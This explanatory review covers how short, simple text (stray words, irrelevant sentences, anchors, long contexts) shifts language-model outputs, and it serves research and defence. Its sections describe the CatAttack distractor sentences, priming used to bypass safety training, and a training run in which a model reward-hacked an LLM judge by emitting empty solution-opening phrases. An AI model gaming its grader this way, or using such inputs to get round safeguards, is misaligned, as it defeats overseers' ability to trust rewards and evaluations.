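# Detecting and Defending Against Simple Priming Inputs to Language Models

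## What is a low-complexity priming input?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one word after another. A priming input is text that shifts the model's later output without giving a good reason for the shift. It is low-complexity if it is short and readable, and a person could write it by hand with no search algorithm and few or no trial runs.

Most such inputs are harmless. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model answered "school bus driver". When the prompt said that the man liked koalas, the model gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. It applied an association with koalas to the man, although liking koalas has no bearing on what he eats. The researchers named this effect semantic leakage. They conceded that people disagree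 about whether it is surprising, since models learn associations in training.

### Where the word comes from

In psychology, priming occurs when a stimulus influences later behaviour without conscious guidance or intention, as *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming* (Sherman and Rivers, 2021) defines it. In the standard example, from a task that dates from 1971, people recognise "doctor" as a real word faster if they have just seen "nurse" than if they have just seen "paper". Most accounts explain this by spreading activation, which *On the other side of the mirror* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2014) describes using a network of linked concepts. Seeing "nurse" activates its entry in memory, and the activation spreads along the links, weakening as it goes, so a close neighbour such as "doctor" is already partly active when it appears. *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology*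 (Molden, 2014) points out that many experiments show the prime openly, and people are unaware only of its influence on them. Once they notice that influence, it often disappears or even reverses.

In a priming experiment of the 1990s, students who had sorted words associated with old age afterwards walked more slowly down a corridor. Other researchers could not reproduce the result, and Lunbeck (2025), reviewing a history of the field, describes how much of the work on primed behaviour lost credibility with it. Sherman and Rivers attribute much of the trouble to study design. The disputed studies mostly showed each participant one kind of prime (the walking study had 15 people per condition), while the reliable ones tested every participant on every combination, usually over hundreds of trials. Experiments on language models are closer to the reliable design, because an experimenter can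 ask the same model the same question with and without the prime as often as the budget allows. The failure to reproduce the walking study is therefore only a weak reason to doubt priming in models. The nurse-and-doctor result, though reliable, is no evidence that models work like people.

The experimental set-up carries over to language models almost unchanged. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) gave seven open models a prime sentence followed by the first few words of a second sentence, and compared the completions with what the models produced from those first words alone. After a sentence like "the woman gave the book to the man", the models were more likely to use the same structure in the next one. In 2023, security researchers began using the word "priming" for simple attacks, made without any optimisation, that got past the safety training of open-source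 models.

The criterion of intention does not carry over to models, since there is no agreed way to check a model for it. The definition instead uses the phrase "without giving a good reason". Text given to a model is supposed to change its output. A note that a shop has moved, for example, should change the answer to a question about its address, and nobody would call that priming. Other remarks plainly carry no information about the question. Cases in between require judgement. For example, a taste for yellow might be very slightly more common among people who drive yellow buses. Gonen and colleagues call an influence undue when the output is more closely related to the stray word than one would expect in natural text.

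### From text to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces the next token, including any standing instructions, the conversation so far and the part of the answer already written. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) explains that no single number means anything by itself, but similar words have embeddings that lie close together. The same idea extends to embeddings of whole sentences. The model then transforms the token embeddings through many layers of calculation, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations.

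At the end come the logits, one raw score for every token the model could produce next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. (Some programming interfaces also return the logarithms of the probabilities, or log-probabilities, to the user.)

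Suppose that only two answers are possible and that their logits are 2 and 0. Softmax gives the first answer a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88. If an irrelevant remark before the question adds 3 to the second logit, the logits become 2 and 3, and the first answer's probability falls to 0.27. Adding 3 to a logit multiplies the odds on that answer by $e^3$, roughly 20, whatever the odds were before.

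### Measuring the effect

The priming effect is the difference between the model's output distribution with the prime and its distribution without it. To measure it, an experimenter needs a control prompt, which is the same request without the priming text, or with neutral text of equal length in its place. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the primed distribution from the unprimed one:

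$D = \sum_a p(a \mid \text{primed}) \, \ln \frac{p(a \mid \text{primed})}{p(a \mid \text{unprimed})}$

The score is the sum, over all possible answers $a$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probability. In the example, this is 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.88) + 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.12), or about 1.0 nat (the unit for natural logarithms). A prime that changes nothing scores 0. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) defines the same quantity as the "persuasion score".

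The divergence is a sensible default, but it depends on the order of the two distributions. In the example, the divergence of the unprimed from the primed distribution is 0.83 nats. The score also depends on how confident the model was before priming. If the logits are 8 and 0 and the prime again adds 3 to the second, the first answer's probability falls from 99.97% to 99.3%. The divergence is only 0.014 nats, even though the second answer has become about twenty times as likely. If that answer is harmful and the model serves millions of people, the twentyfold rise matters more than the small divergence.

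KL divergence also doesn't show which answers a context makes more likely, which is what an attacker cares about. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore propose a targeted score that measures how far a context pushes the original distribution towards a chosen one. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how far.

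Answers can run to many tokens, and it is impossible to list every possible answer, so Du and colleagues used the distribution over the next token as a stand-in for the whole answer. They tested, on one model and 122 question topics, whether contexts that changed the model's answer also had higher scores. This held with statistical significance in 59% of topics for open questions, but in only 34% for yes-or-no questions. High scores and changed answers are therefore related, but only loosely.

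The alternative is to ask many times and count the answers. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) did this with 360 sentence templates and five open models. In one template, a mechanic informs a customer that someone "had completed the repair", and the model must choose "he" or "she" for the mechanic. The prime is an extra sentence that uses a masculine or feminine pronoun for the *customer*, which gives no information about the mechanic. It shifted the choice in all five models, and the feminine pronoun shifted it more. A second kind of control added an unrelated sentence with no pronouns. These sentences also shifted the answers, generally by less, although in Llama 3.1 8B the average shift from the pronouns was not clearly larger. Comparing the primed prompt only with a bare one would therefore have attributed to the pronoun some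 of the shift that any extra sentence produces.

When probabilities are unavailable and answers are free text, embeddings offer a cruder test. Gonen and colleagues embedded the stray concept ("koalas"), the answer to the control prompt and the answer to the primed prompt, then counted how often the primed answer was closer to the concept than the control answer did. Across 13 models and three ways of computing similarity, the rate ranged from 61% to 86%, compared with 50% expected by chance. This rate measures how often answers shift towards the prime but not how far, because a small shift counts as much as a large one.

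### What "low complexity" can mean

People use "low-complexity" to mean at least four things: that a text is short, that it is easy to read, that little computation went into finding it, or that its writer made few queries to the model first. Anyone who has the text can measure its length and readability, but it may show no trace of the computation or queries behind it. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) points to search methods whose results stay readable. An optimised prompt, which an algorithm finds by trying many variants against a model, can therefore look as if a person wrote it, though its effect inside the model may differ. Conversely, fifty pages of ordinary prose that someone pastes in on a whim are long but took no computation or trial queries to find.

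A defender has to distinguish between these because a defense against one may not work against another. For example, a cap on message length will not stop a one-line prime, and a limit on repeated queries will not stop one that works the first time.

On the textual side, the largest body of evidence is Creo and colleagues' analysis of 2.2 million real conversations. They asked whether jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce content that its safety training should make it refuse, look more complicated than ordinary use. The conversations came from six public collections published in 2023 and 2024, including general chatbot logs and data from two red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference. Software scored each conversation for toxicity. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the model's side passed a threshold (36,288 conversations),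 as a failed jailbreak if only the user's side did (73,941), and as normal otherwise.

From these, the researchers drew a balanced sample of about 104,000 conversations and computed twelve measures, including length, standard readability formulas, variety of vocabulary, how well the text compresses, and how well a small language model predicts it. Nearly every difference is statistically significant in samples this large, so they looked at effect sizes using Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two groups overlap completely. They treated absolute values under 0.15 as negligible. Of 36 comparisons, 33 were negligible. The other three all compared successful jailbreaks with normal conversations, and the differences were small: 0.20 for length in words, −0.18 for variety of vocabulary, and −0.16 for compression. A delta of 0.20 means that a random text from the wordier group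 is longer than a random text from the other group about 60% of the time. Vocabulary variety and compression both vary with length in this data, so the three results may largely reflect a single difference.

Insensitive measures do not seem to explain why jailbreaks in general differed so little from small talk. The same measures found much larger differences between prompts from the two DEF CON hacking contests, which were held in different years (−0.45 for length).

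The study's weak point is that it labels users by toxicity score, which does not measure intent or whether anyone got past a safeguard. It counts a user who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return as a successful jailbreaker, but counts a user who draws out dangerous instructions in a calm, polite exchange as normal. Low-complexity priming inputs are polite, ordinary-looking text, so the study may have put many of the most relevant cases in the wrong group. It also ran no control prompts, so its results cannot show whether any wording caused any answer, and it reports nothing about computation or queries.

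Creo and colleagues also suggest that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks become. But the data only cover what users tried with the models of that period. If simple attempts worked well enough, users had no reason to try complicated ones, and the data would look the same without any such limit. It seems safe to draw the narrower conclusion that a filter for elaborate or strange text would have missed most of what this study classified as jailbreaks.

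### Accidents, attacks and kinds of harm

Priming can happen by accident. Researchers wrote the koala sentence to cause it, but a user who mentions a pet before asking about dinner could cause it unintentionally. Accidental priming mostly reduces accuracy. Gonen and colleagues note that a strong association in one part of a question can outweigh the part that matters, making the answer wrong.

Accidental priming can also affect safety. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) describes tests in which three of Anthropic's Claude models received examples irrelevant to the task before the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar spread of answers under every condition. In the other two models, the irrelevant examples were associated with a shift towards darker content, even when the numbers in them had positive associations. The proposed explanation, a mismatch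 of style between the examples and the expected answer, is a guess, and three models from one company are too few to support a general conclusion.

Priming can also compromise confidentiality, though this risk is less obvious. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) examines cases where the priming concept is a secret that the model has instructions to hide. The model writes unrelated fiction, and a second model tries to identify the secret from the theme of the writing, given two candidates. No one has to ask for the secret, and a filter for direct disclosure would miss a leak of this kind.

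Deliberate priming can also harm either safety or accuracy. An attacker may try to get a model to drop a refusal, which harms safety. A seller may plant a flattering but empty phrase on a product page to try to sway a shopping assistant's recommendation, which harms accuracy, and a safety filter would have no reason to flag the wording. The divergence is the same whether or not the writer intended it, so other evidence is needed to establish intent, or to establish that the model just generalises badly from its training.

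## How far can simple text shift what a model says?

### One stray word

A single stray word is about the weakest cue researchers have tested. Gonen and colleagues ran an embedding test on the koala prompt and others like it. The test produces a score called the Leak-Rate. Each pair of answers scores 1 if the primed answer is closer to the stray word than the control answer is, 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. If a model answers "pizza" without the koalas and "eucalyptus leaves" with them, the pair scores 1. The Leak-Rate is the average score over all pairs, as a percentage, so a word with no influence would give 50%.

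The 2024 study tested 109 handwritten prompts on GPT and Llama models that are now old. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made their leakage worse. On one measure of similarity, it raised the Leak-Rate from 69.6% to 78.1% for Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and from 71.6% to 76.3% for the 70B version. Size had no clear effect. The largest Llama 2 base model leaked more than the smallest on two measures of similarity and less on the third.

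Such answers might still be guesses about the person whose tastes the prompt describes. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation in *Guilt by Association* by using prompts about two different people. In "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", the first sentence has no bearing on Michael. Across 246 such prompts, the Leak-Rate stayed well above 50% in all nine models tested, and in four it was higher than when both sentences were about the same person.

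The control prompts had no first sentence. This would be a serious flaw in most priming experiments, because any extra sentence can change an answer. It matters less here because the Leak-Rate counts only shifts towards the concept, and there is no obvious reason why an arbitrary sentence would push answers towards koalas.

A second experiment by Chen and colleagues did include a neutral control sentence. Models read either "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" or the neutral "Someone was walking down the street", then gave the person's likely gender. With places and activities that people associate with women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124 concepts, including male-associated ones, describing a mere encounter with the concept shifted answers 73% as much as describing engagement with it, such as shopping at the store. In four base models (models without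 instruction tuning), the encounter nearly doubled the odds of the stereotyped pronoun. Concepts with no gender association also nudged these models towards "she", so the effect of female-associated concepts may be a little smaller than it appears.

The larger of the two Llama base models shifted slightly more than the smaller. Eight of the nine models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the ninth was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. The study therefore shows that leakage persisted in fairly recent models, but not that it persists in the strongest models of late 2026.

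### Sentence structure

A prime can also pass on its grammar, as Pucci and colleagues found with the forms "gave the book to the man" and "gave the man the book". Averaging their figures over the seven models shows how often each form completed an opening such as "The student sent the":

| Text before the opening | "Gave the book to the man" form | "Gave the man the book" form |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 3% |
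| A sentence in neither form | 9% | 3% |
| A sentence in the other form | 20% | 4% |
| A sentence in the same form | 27% | 9% |
| A sentence in the same form, with a noun carried over | 33% | 21% |

A matching prime adds 18 points to the first column compared with a bare opening. A prime in the other form adds 11, perhaps because it also describes somebody giving or sending something, so only about 7 points are specific to the grammar. A study that used only the bare opening as its control would have made the effect of grammar look more than twice as large.

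In each of the three model families that came in two sizes, the larger model showed a stronger priming effect for both forms, measured against a prime in the other form. For the first form, the difference grew from 3.8 points in Qwen3 1.7B to 11.2 in Qwen3 8B.

These rates come from software that labelled the completions and agreed with human labels 86% to 90% of the time. The researchers also labelled 2,700 completions by hand. In that smaller set, most differences were in the same direction, but only 1 of 12 comparisons between an unrelated prime and a baseline remained statistically significant after correction. Each condition had 100 completions, so such a test would often miss a difference of a few percentage points.

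Completions that copied the grammatical structure of the prime also repeated more of its words and stayed closer to its meaning. This is only a correlation, so it does not show whether the repeated words strengthen the repeated grammar or the reverse.

### Irrelevant sentences in reasoning problems

Maths problems have right answers, unlike open-ended completions, so an experimenter can count how many errors an irrelevant sentence causes. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm called CatAttack to find such sentences. One model revised each problem up to 20 times, adding irrelevant text until DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of the altered problems also caused errors in DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons in writing before it answers. From these, the researchers picked three sentences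 that can be added to any problem: some advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question that suggests a wrong number. All three are short and readable, but they are optimised prompts because a search produced them.

On a sample of 225 problems, the three sentences together raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%. The combined figure counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. A model that errs at random 1.5% of the time will err at least once in three tries on 4.4% of problems, so chance alone could produce the whole increase unless the baseline also allowed three tries. The paper does not make clear whether it did.

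The figures for single sentences are more informative. The misleading question doubled R1's errors and the advice multiplied them by 1.7. The cat fact left them unchanged, although Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Since 1.5% of 225 is only three or four problems, even the doubling is based on few cases. The sentences also made answers longer, with 28% of R1's responses growing to more than one and a half times their original length. But response length varies between runs anyway, and the paper gives no figure for rerunning the original problem.

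Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, ran a larger test with clearer results. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, five times each, with and without an added passage of about 37 words that looked relevant but did not change the correct answer. The models got 58.7% of answers right without the passage, and accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points when it was added. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, by as much as 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, well within the noise.

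Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.1% in models that reason by default and from 44.3% to 30.4% in models with no reasoning mode. These losses, 11.4 and 13.9 percentage points, are statistically indistinguishable. Proportionally, however, the reasoning models lost less, about a sixth of their correct answers compared with nearly a third for the others. They also make fewer errors with or without the passage, so a user who expects distractions should still prefer them.

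Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the damage from the passage. The passage did the most damage on problems the models had rated as easy without it, lowering accuracy by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter and 6.1 in the hardest. Part of that gap exists because the models had never solved 42% of the cases in the hardest quarter even without the passage, so it could not lower their accuracy on those cases.

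The experiment has no control passage of equal length that is plainly off-topic. It seems unlikely that 37 extra words alone would lower a model's score by 12 points, but the data cannot rule it out. The data also don't show whether the passage lowered the score because it was irrelevant or because it seemed relevant. A plausible but useless detail about a firm's costs is much harder to dismiss than a stray fact about cats.

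Larger models clearly cope better with arithmetic mistakes in a partial solution they have to continue, which is a related problem. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), such mistakes lowered accuracy by 56% for Gemma 3 4B but only 7% for GPT-5.2. This is probably because a capable model can recompute a wrong step and discard it, whereas an irrelevant passage contains no error to find.

### Anchoring numbers

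The misleading question in the CatAttack study is an example of anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls a later estimate towards it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) measures the pull with an index:

$A = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$

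The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates move in proportion to them. For example, if anchors of 10 and 1,000 lead to estimates of 50 and 200, the index is ln 4 / ln 100, or 0.30.

An anchor can also be evidence, so a high index is not always a fault. To account for this, the same paper presents identical numbers in two ways, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as coming from a reliable reference source. A model should use the reliable number and ignore the random one. Only the random number's effect counts as priming, and subtracting its index from the reliable number's index measures how well the model distinguishes the two.

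Other design choices matter too. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, anchor distance, question and other settings to demonstrate that a researcher's choices can lead to different conclusions. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) includes the classic anchoring question about African countries in the United Nations but leaves it out of the totals because the experiment may have been in the models' training data.

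The effect also appears in the logits. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in which one wrong option matched the anchor. The gap between the logits of the correct option and the anchor option tracked how far the anchor swayed the models' answers.

Anchoring persists in newer models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on thirty management decisions. Each decision had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, taken from research on six human biases. Anchoring was the only bias that moved the models in the same direction as people, and the effect was large (1.89 standard deviations). Presenting the same choice as a gain or a loss reliably moved them in the opposite direction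 from people.

More reasoning did not reduce the biases, but the experiment covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. GPT-5.1 used about 118 tokens of reasoning whatever limit Kraishan set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. The experiment therefore does not show whether much longer reasoning would help.

Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering seemed to reduce anchoring. Anchoring fell on all five questions that tested for it, though with so few questions the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction adds only one line of text, so it deserves a larger trial.

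### Empty answers that judges accept

Some of the largest effects come from text with almost no content. Developers often use one language model to grade another's responses. The grading model, or judge, receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and marks the response as correct or incorrect. That grade can then serve as the reward in training.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a flaw in this arrangement when one of their training runs collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was producing only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, and the judge kept rewarding it. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, among them a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases. They used questions from five test sets and counted how often each judge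 marked such a response as correct:

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Repaired 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The blank space serves as a control for measuring how much the phrases add. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5 72B accepted a blank 89.0% of the time and the most successful phrase 90.9% of the time. The phrase added almost nothing, so this judge's problem was that it approved empty answers. On the same problems, GPT-4o accepted a blank 35.9% of the time and one of the opening phrases 53.6% of the time, so the words did affect that judge. Claude 4 Sonnet's highest acceptance rate was for the blank, on harder maths problems.

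One explanation is that a judge solves the question itself and then compares its own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. Removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced Qwen2.5 72B's average on the school problems from 87.6% to zero, which supports this explanation. But its average on open-ended questions fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

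Larger judges were not safer. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses in its family but was nearly useless as a judge. The acceptance rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 to 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five lowered the average rate for the 72B model from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for the 7B model from 12.6% to 40.4%. The newest models in the study were not always better either, as Claude 4 Sonnet's worst-case rate was higher than the older GPT-4o's. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current ones.

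Zhao and colleagues repaired the flaw with extra training data. They had a model write solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as incorrect answers. After checking that none of the ten test responses was among the fragments, they added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained Qwen2.5 7B on the combined set. The average false-positive rate fell from 12.6% to 0.1%. The repaired judge also agreed with human graders more than the original did, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.80 on Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so it had not simply learned to reject everything.

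Most of the improvement seems to come from training on ordinary grading examples rather than from the added fragments. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, already averaged 1.1%. The fragments helped most in the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The fix targets phrases that begin a solution, and the researchers leave open whether phrases that typically come at the end would still fool the judge.

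### Long conversations and long reading

A model's context can also fill up with material that nobody intended as an attack. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them hold a conversation or read at length, and then asked again. They recorded the models' stated beliefs and their behaviour, which was the action or software tool a model chose when each option implied a position. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for example, would imply support for veganism.

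In the deliberate condition, a second model argued with the first for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a two-sided debate and in 72.7% after one-sided persuasion with relevant facts. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%. Stated positions mostly changed within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept shifting throughout the conversation.

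In the reading condition, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, without anyone trying to persuade them, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Stated positions changed in 13.5% of cases for GPT-5, 18.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 27.2% for Grok 4. When models did their own web research, the rates were between 1.7% and 10.8%, perhaps because the research software kept short summaries in the context instead of whole documents.

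Stated beliefs were an unreliable guide to behaviour. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions (40.0%) more often than its stated views (24.9%), while GPT-5 changed its stated views (54.7%) more often than its actions (40.6%). Auditors who only ask a model for its opinions could therefore miss much of the change in its behaviour.

The persuasion and reading conditions used different questions, so the results don't establish that persuasion is several times as powerful as reading. The safety questions in the persuasion condition were also ones on which the two models initially disagreed. The comparison between models is sounder, and it gives little reason to expect that the effect will disappear as models improve. Geng and colleagues attribute the small shifts of two open models after reading to a limited ability to learn from long contexts. If they are right, models that use long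 contexts better will shift more.

Much of this is also not priming in the strict sense, because political books contain arguments, and an argument can be a good reason to change an answer. To separate the arguments from the general tone, the researchers masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. Grok 4 changed its answers in 90% of cases when given intact conservative books, and in 90% when the 200 closest sentences were masked. The researchers infer that broad framing has more effect than specific information. But the 50 closest sentences alone also changed its answers in 90% of cases. Both results would follow if almost any political text, or any long text at all, changed Grok 4's answers to these questions.

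The main results lack two controls that would show how much of the shift the text caused: a neutral text of equal length, such as a cookery book, and a repeat of the question with nothing in between. Without the repeat, we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway, and a model that picks at random between two options changes its answer half the time. Some of the shift is probably real, because the model's stated positions tended to move towards the politics of the text it had read, which random variation would not produce. But the percentages also include an unknown number of random changes, so they are best read as upper limits.

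## Why does a little context have so much influence?

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a wide variety of documents, and the right prediction depends on the kind of document. "The parties agree" continues differently in a contract than in a short story about a divorce. To predict well, a model has to use the text so far to narrow down what kind of document it is continuing. On this account, everything in the context is evidence about the kind of document, including remarks the user thought irrelevant.

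A small amount of evidence can change a probability substantially. Suppose that one document in fifty is a parody, and that a certain phrase is ten times as common in parodies as in other documents. Before the phrase appears, the odds that a document is a parody are 1 to 49. By Bayes' rule, the phrase multiplies those odds by ten, to 10 to 49, so the probability rises from 2% to 17%. A second phrase of the same strength, if independent of the first, raises it to 67%.

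This account helps make sense of the koala prompts. A text that opens with koalas is usually about koalas, so the word is good evidence of the topic even when it has no bearing on what Michael eats. The account fits less well with the finding that instruction tuning increased leakage, since a tuned model should be answering questions rather than continuing documents.

Since 2021, researchers have held that the examples in a prompt mainly identify a task the model already knows. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which reviews the history of this view, describes later experiments in which models recognised a task from examples even without correct labels, as one would expect if the view is right. Learning a new pairing of inputs and labels turned out to be a separate ability.

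The cleanest support comes from small models trained on data the experimenters control, because the correct Bayesian answer is then known. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained such models on several tasks. In one, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next draw. It can compare the draws with the urns in its training data or estimate the proportions from the draws alone. The models shifted between these strategies as the researchers varied the number of urns and the length of training, and a formula with three fitted parameters predicted their behaviour almost perfectly.

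### The belief-dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the same idea to full-size language models. If $p$ is the probability that a model shows some behaviour, their formula is:

$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$

The left side is the log-odds of the behaviour. On the right, $b$ is the starting inclination, which is negative for unlikely behaviour. $N$ is the number of examples of the behaviour in the context, $\gamma$ is their strength, and $\alpha$ is the rate of diminishing returns. With $\alpha = 0$, every example adds the same amount, while with $\alpha = 0.5$, sixteen examples have only four times the effect of one.

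Take $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and suppose that a prime raises $b$ to −2:

| Examples in context | Log-odds without the prime | Probability without the prime | Probability with the prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The tipping point is where the log-odds reach zero, beyond which the behaviour is more likely than not. Solving for $N$ gives $N^* = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, which is 4², or 16 examples, without the prime and 2², or 4 examples, with it. The prime halves the log-odds gap that the examples must close, but cuts the number needed to a quarter because each additional example adds less than the one before.

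The prime always adds 2 to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the number of examples in the context. It raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples, 38 points with 4 or 16, and 10 points with 36. Someone who tests a prime only on a bare question might therefore underestimate its effect in a long conversation that already leans the same way.

In their experiments, Bigelow and colleagues changed $b$ by activation steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, and not with text. Treating a written prime as a change in $b$, as this example does, assumes that the prime adds the same amount to the log-odds however many examples come after it. That assumption seems a sensible first approximation, but the steering results don't establish it.

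### How well the formula fits

The main tests used five sets of attitudes that models don't normally express, such as narcissism. The context contained up to 128 questions with answers that fitted the attitude, followed by a new yes-or-no question. The researchers used the logits to calculate the probability of the answer that matched the attitude. They repeated this at many steering strengths, fitted the formula to some of the results and used it to predict the rest.

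Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The formula also predicted the tipping points, with correlations of 0.97 for the smaller Llama and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen. The fit was looser (0.87) for traits that models already favour, such as an interest in science. The 70B model needed far fewer examples than the smaller ones, often only a few, so greater capability made it easier to shift in this test.

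These impressive numbers are weaker evidence for the theory than they look, because many S-shaped curves with a few adjustable parameters would fit data that rise from near 0 to near 1. The formula also fits average behaviour better than behaviour on single prompts, and in at least one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Another weakness is that every example in a context pointed the same way, so the main experiment couldn't show whether models weight each piece of evidence properly. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) tested this directly by showing seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asking which of two target letters had appeared more often. Every letter should count equally in this task. When the models answered immediately, the last few letters dominated, those in the middle counted for little, and the models did about as well as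 guessing.

So a prime's position probably matters, at least for direct answers, but the formula has no term for it. Heavy weight on recent items might also partly explain why returns diminish, since older examples would lose influence as new ones arrive.

Written reasoning made the weights nearly equal. In the transcripts that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models reread the letters and kept running counts in writing. Kraishan found no such benefit from reasoning against anchoring, perhaps because estimating an unfamiliar quantity, unlike counting, has no explicit procedure to follow. Over ten games in one conversation, direct answers became more confident and less accurate, even with a verdict after each one.

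### Inference or copying?

Much of this behaviour could come from copying, which is simpler than inferring what kind of document the text is. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that a copying mechanism underlies much of what models learn from context. It relies on attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier positions in the text. One head records which token came before each token. A second, the induction head, uses that record to find earlier occurrences of the current token and makes whatever followed them more likely. If "Mrs" came before "Okafor" on the first page, "Okafor" becomes a likely continuation the next time "Mrs" appears. Copying would also help explain why, in Pucci and colleagues' experiment, sentence structure carried over more strongly when the prime and target shared a noun.

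Both views have been applied to a toy task that Park and colleagues devised in 2025. Sixteen unrelated words are placed on a four-by-four grid. The model is not shown the grid. It reads a long sequence of words generated by a random walk between neighbours, and has to predict the next word. After about a thousand words, Llama 3.1 8B assigns roughly 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. When plotted, its activations for the sixteen words also come to resemble the grid. Park and colleagues inferred that the model had built a map of the grid and was using it.

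Arditi (2026), in the ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argued that copying is enough to explain this learning. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, while switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. Switching off the heads that record the previous token cut accuracy to about 0.30. Picking one of the sixteen words at random would score about 0.20.

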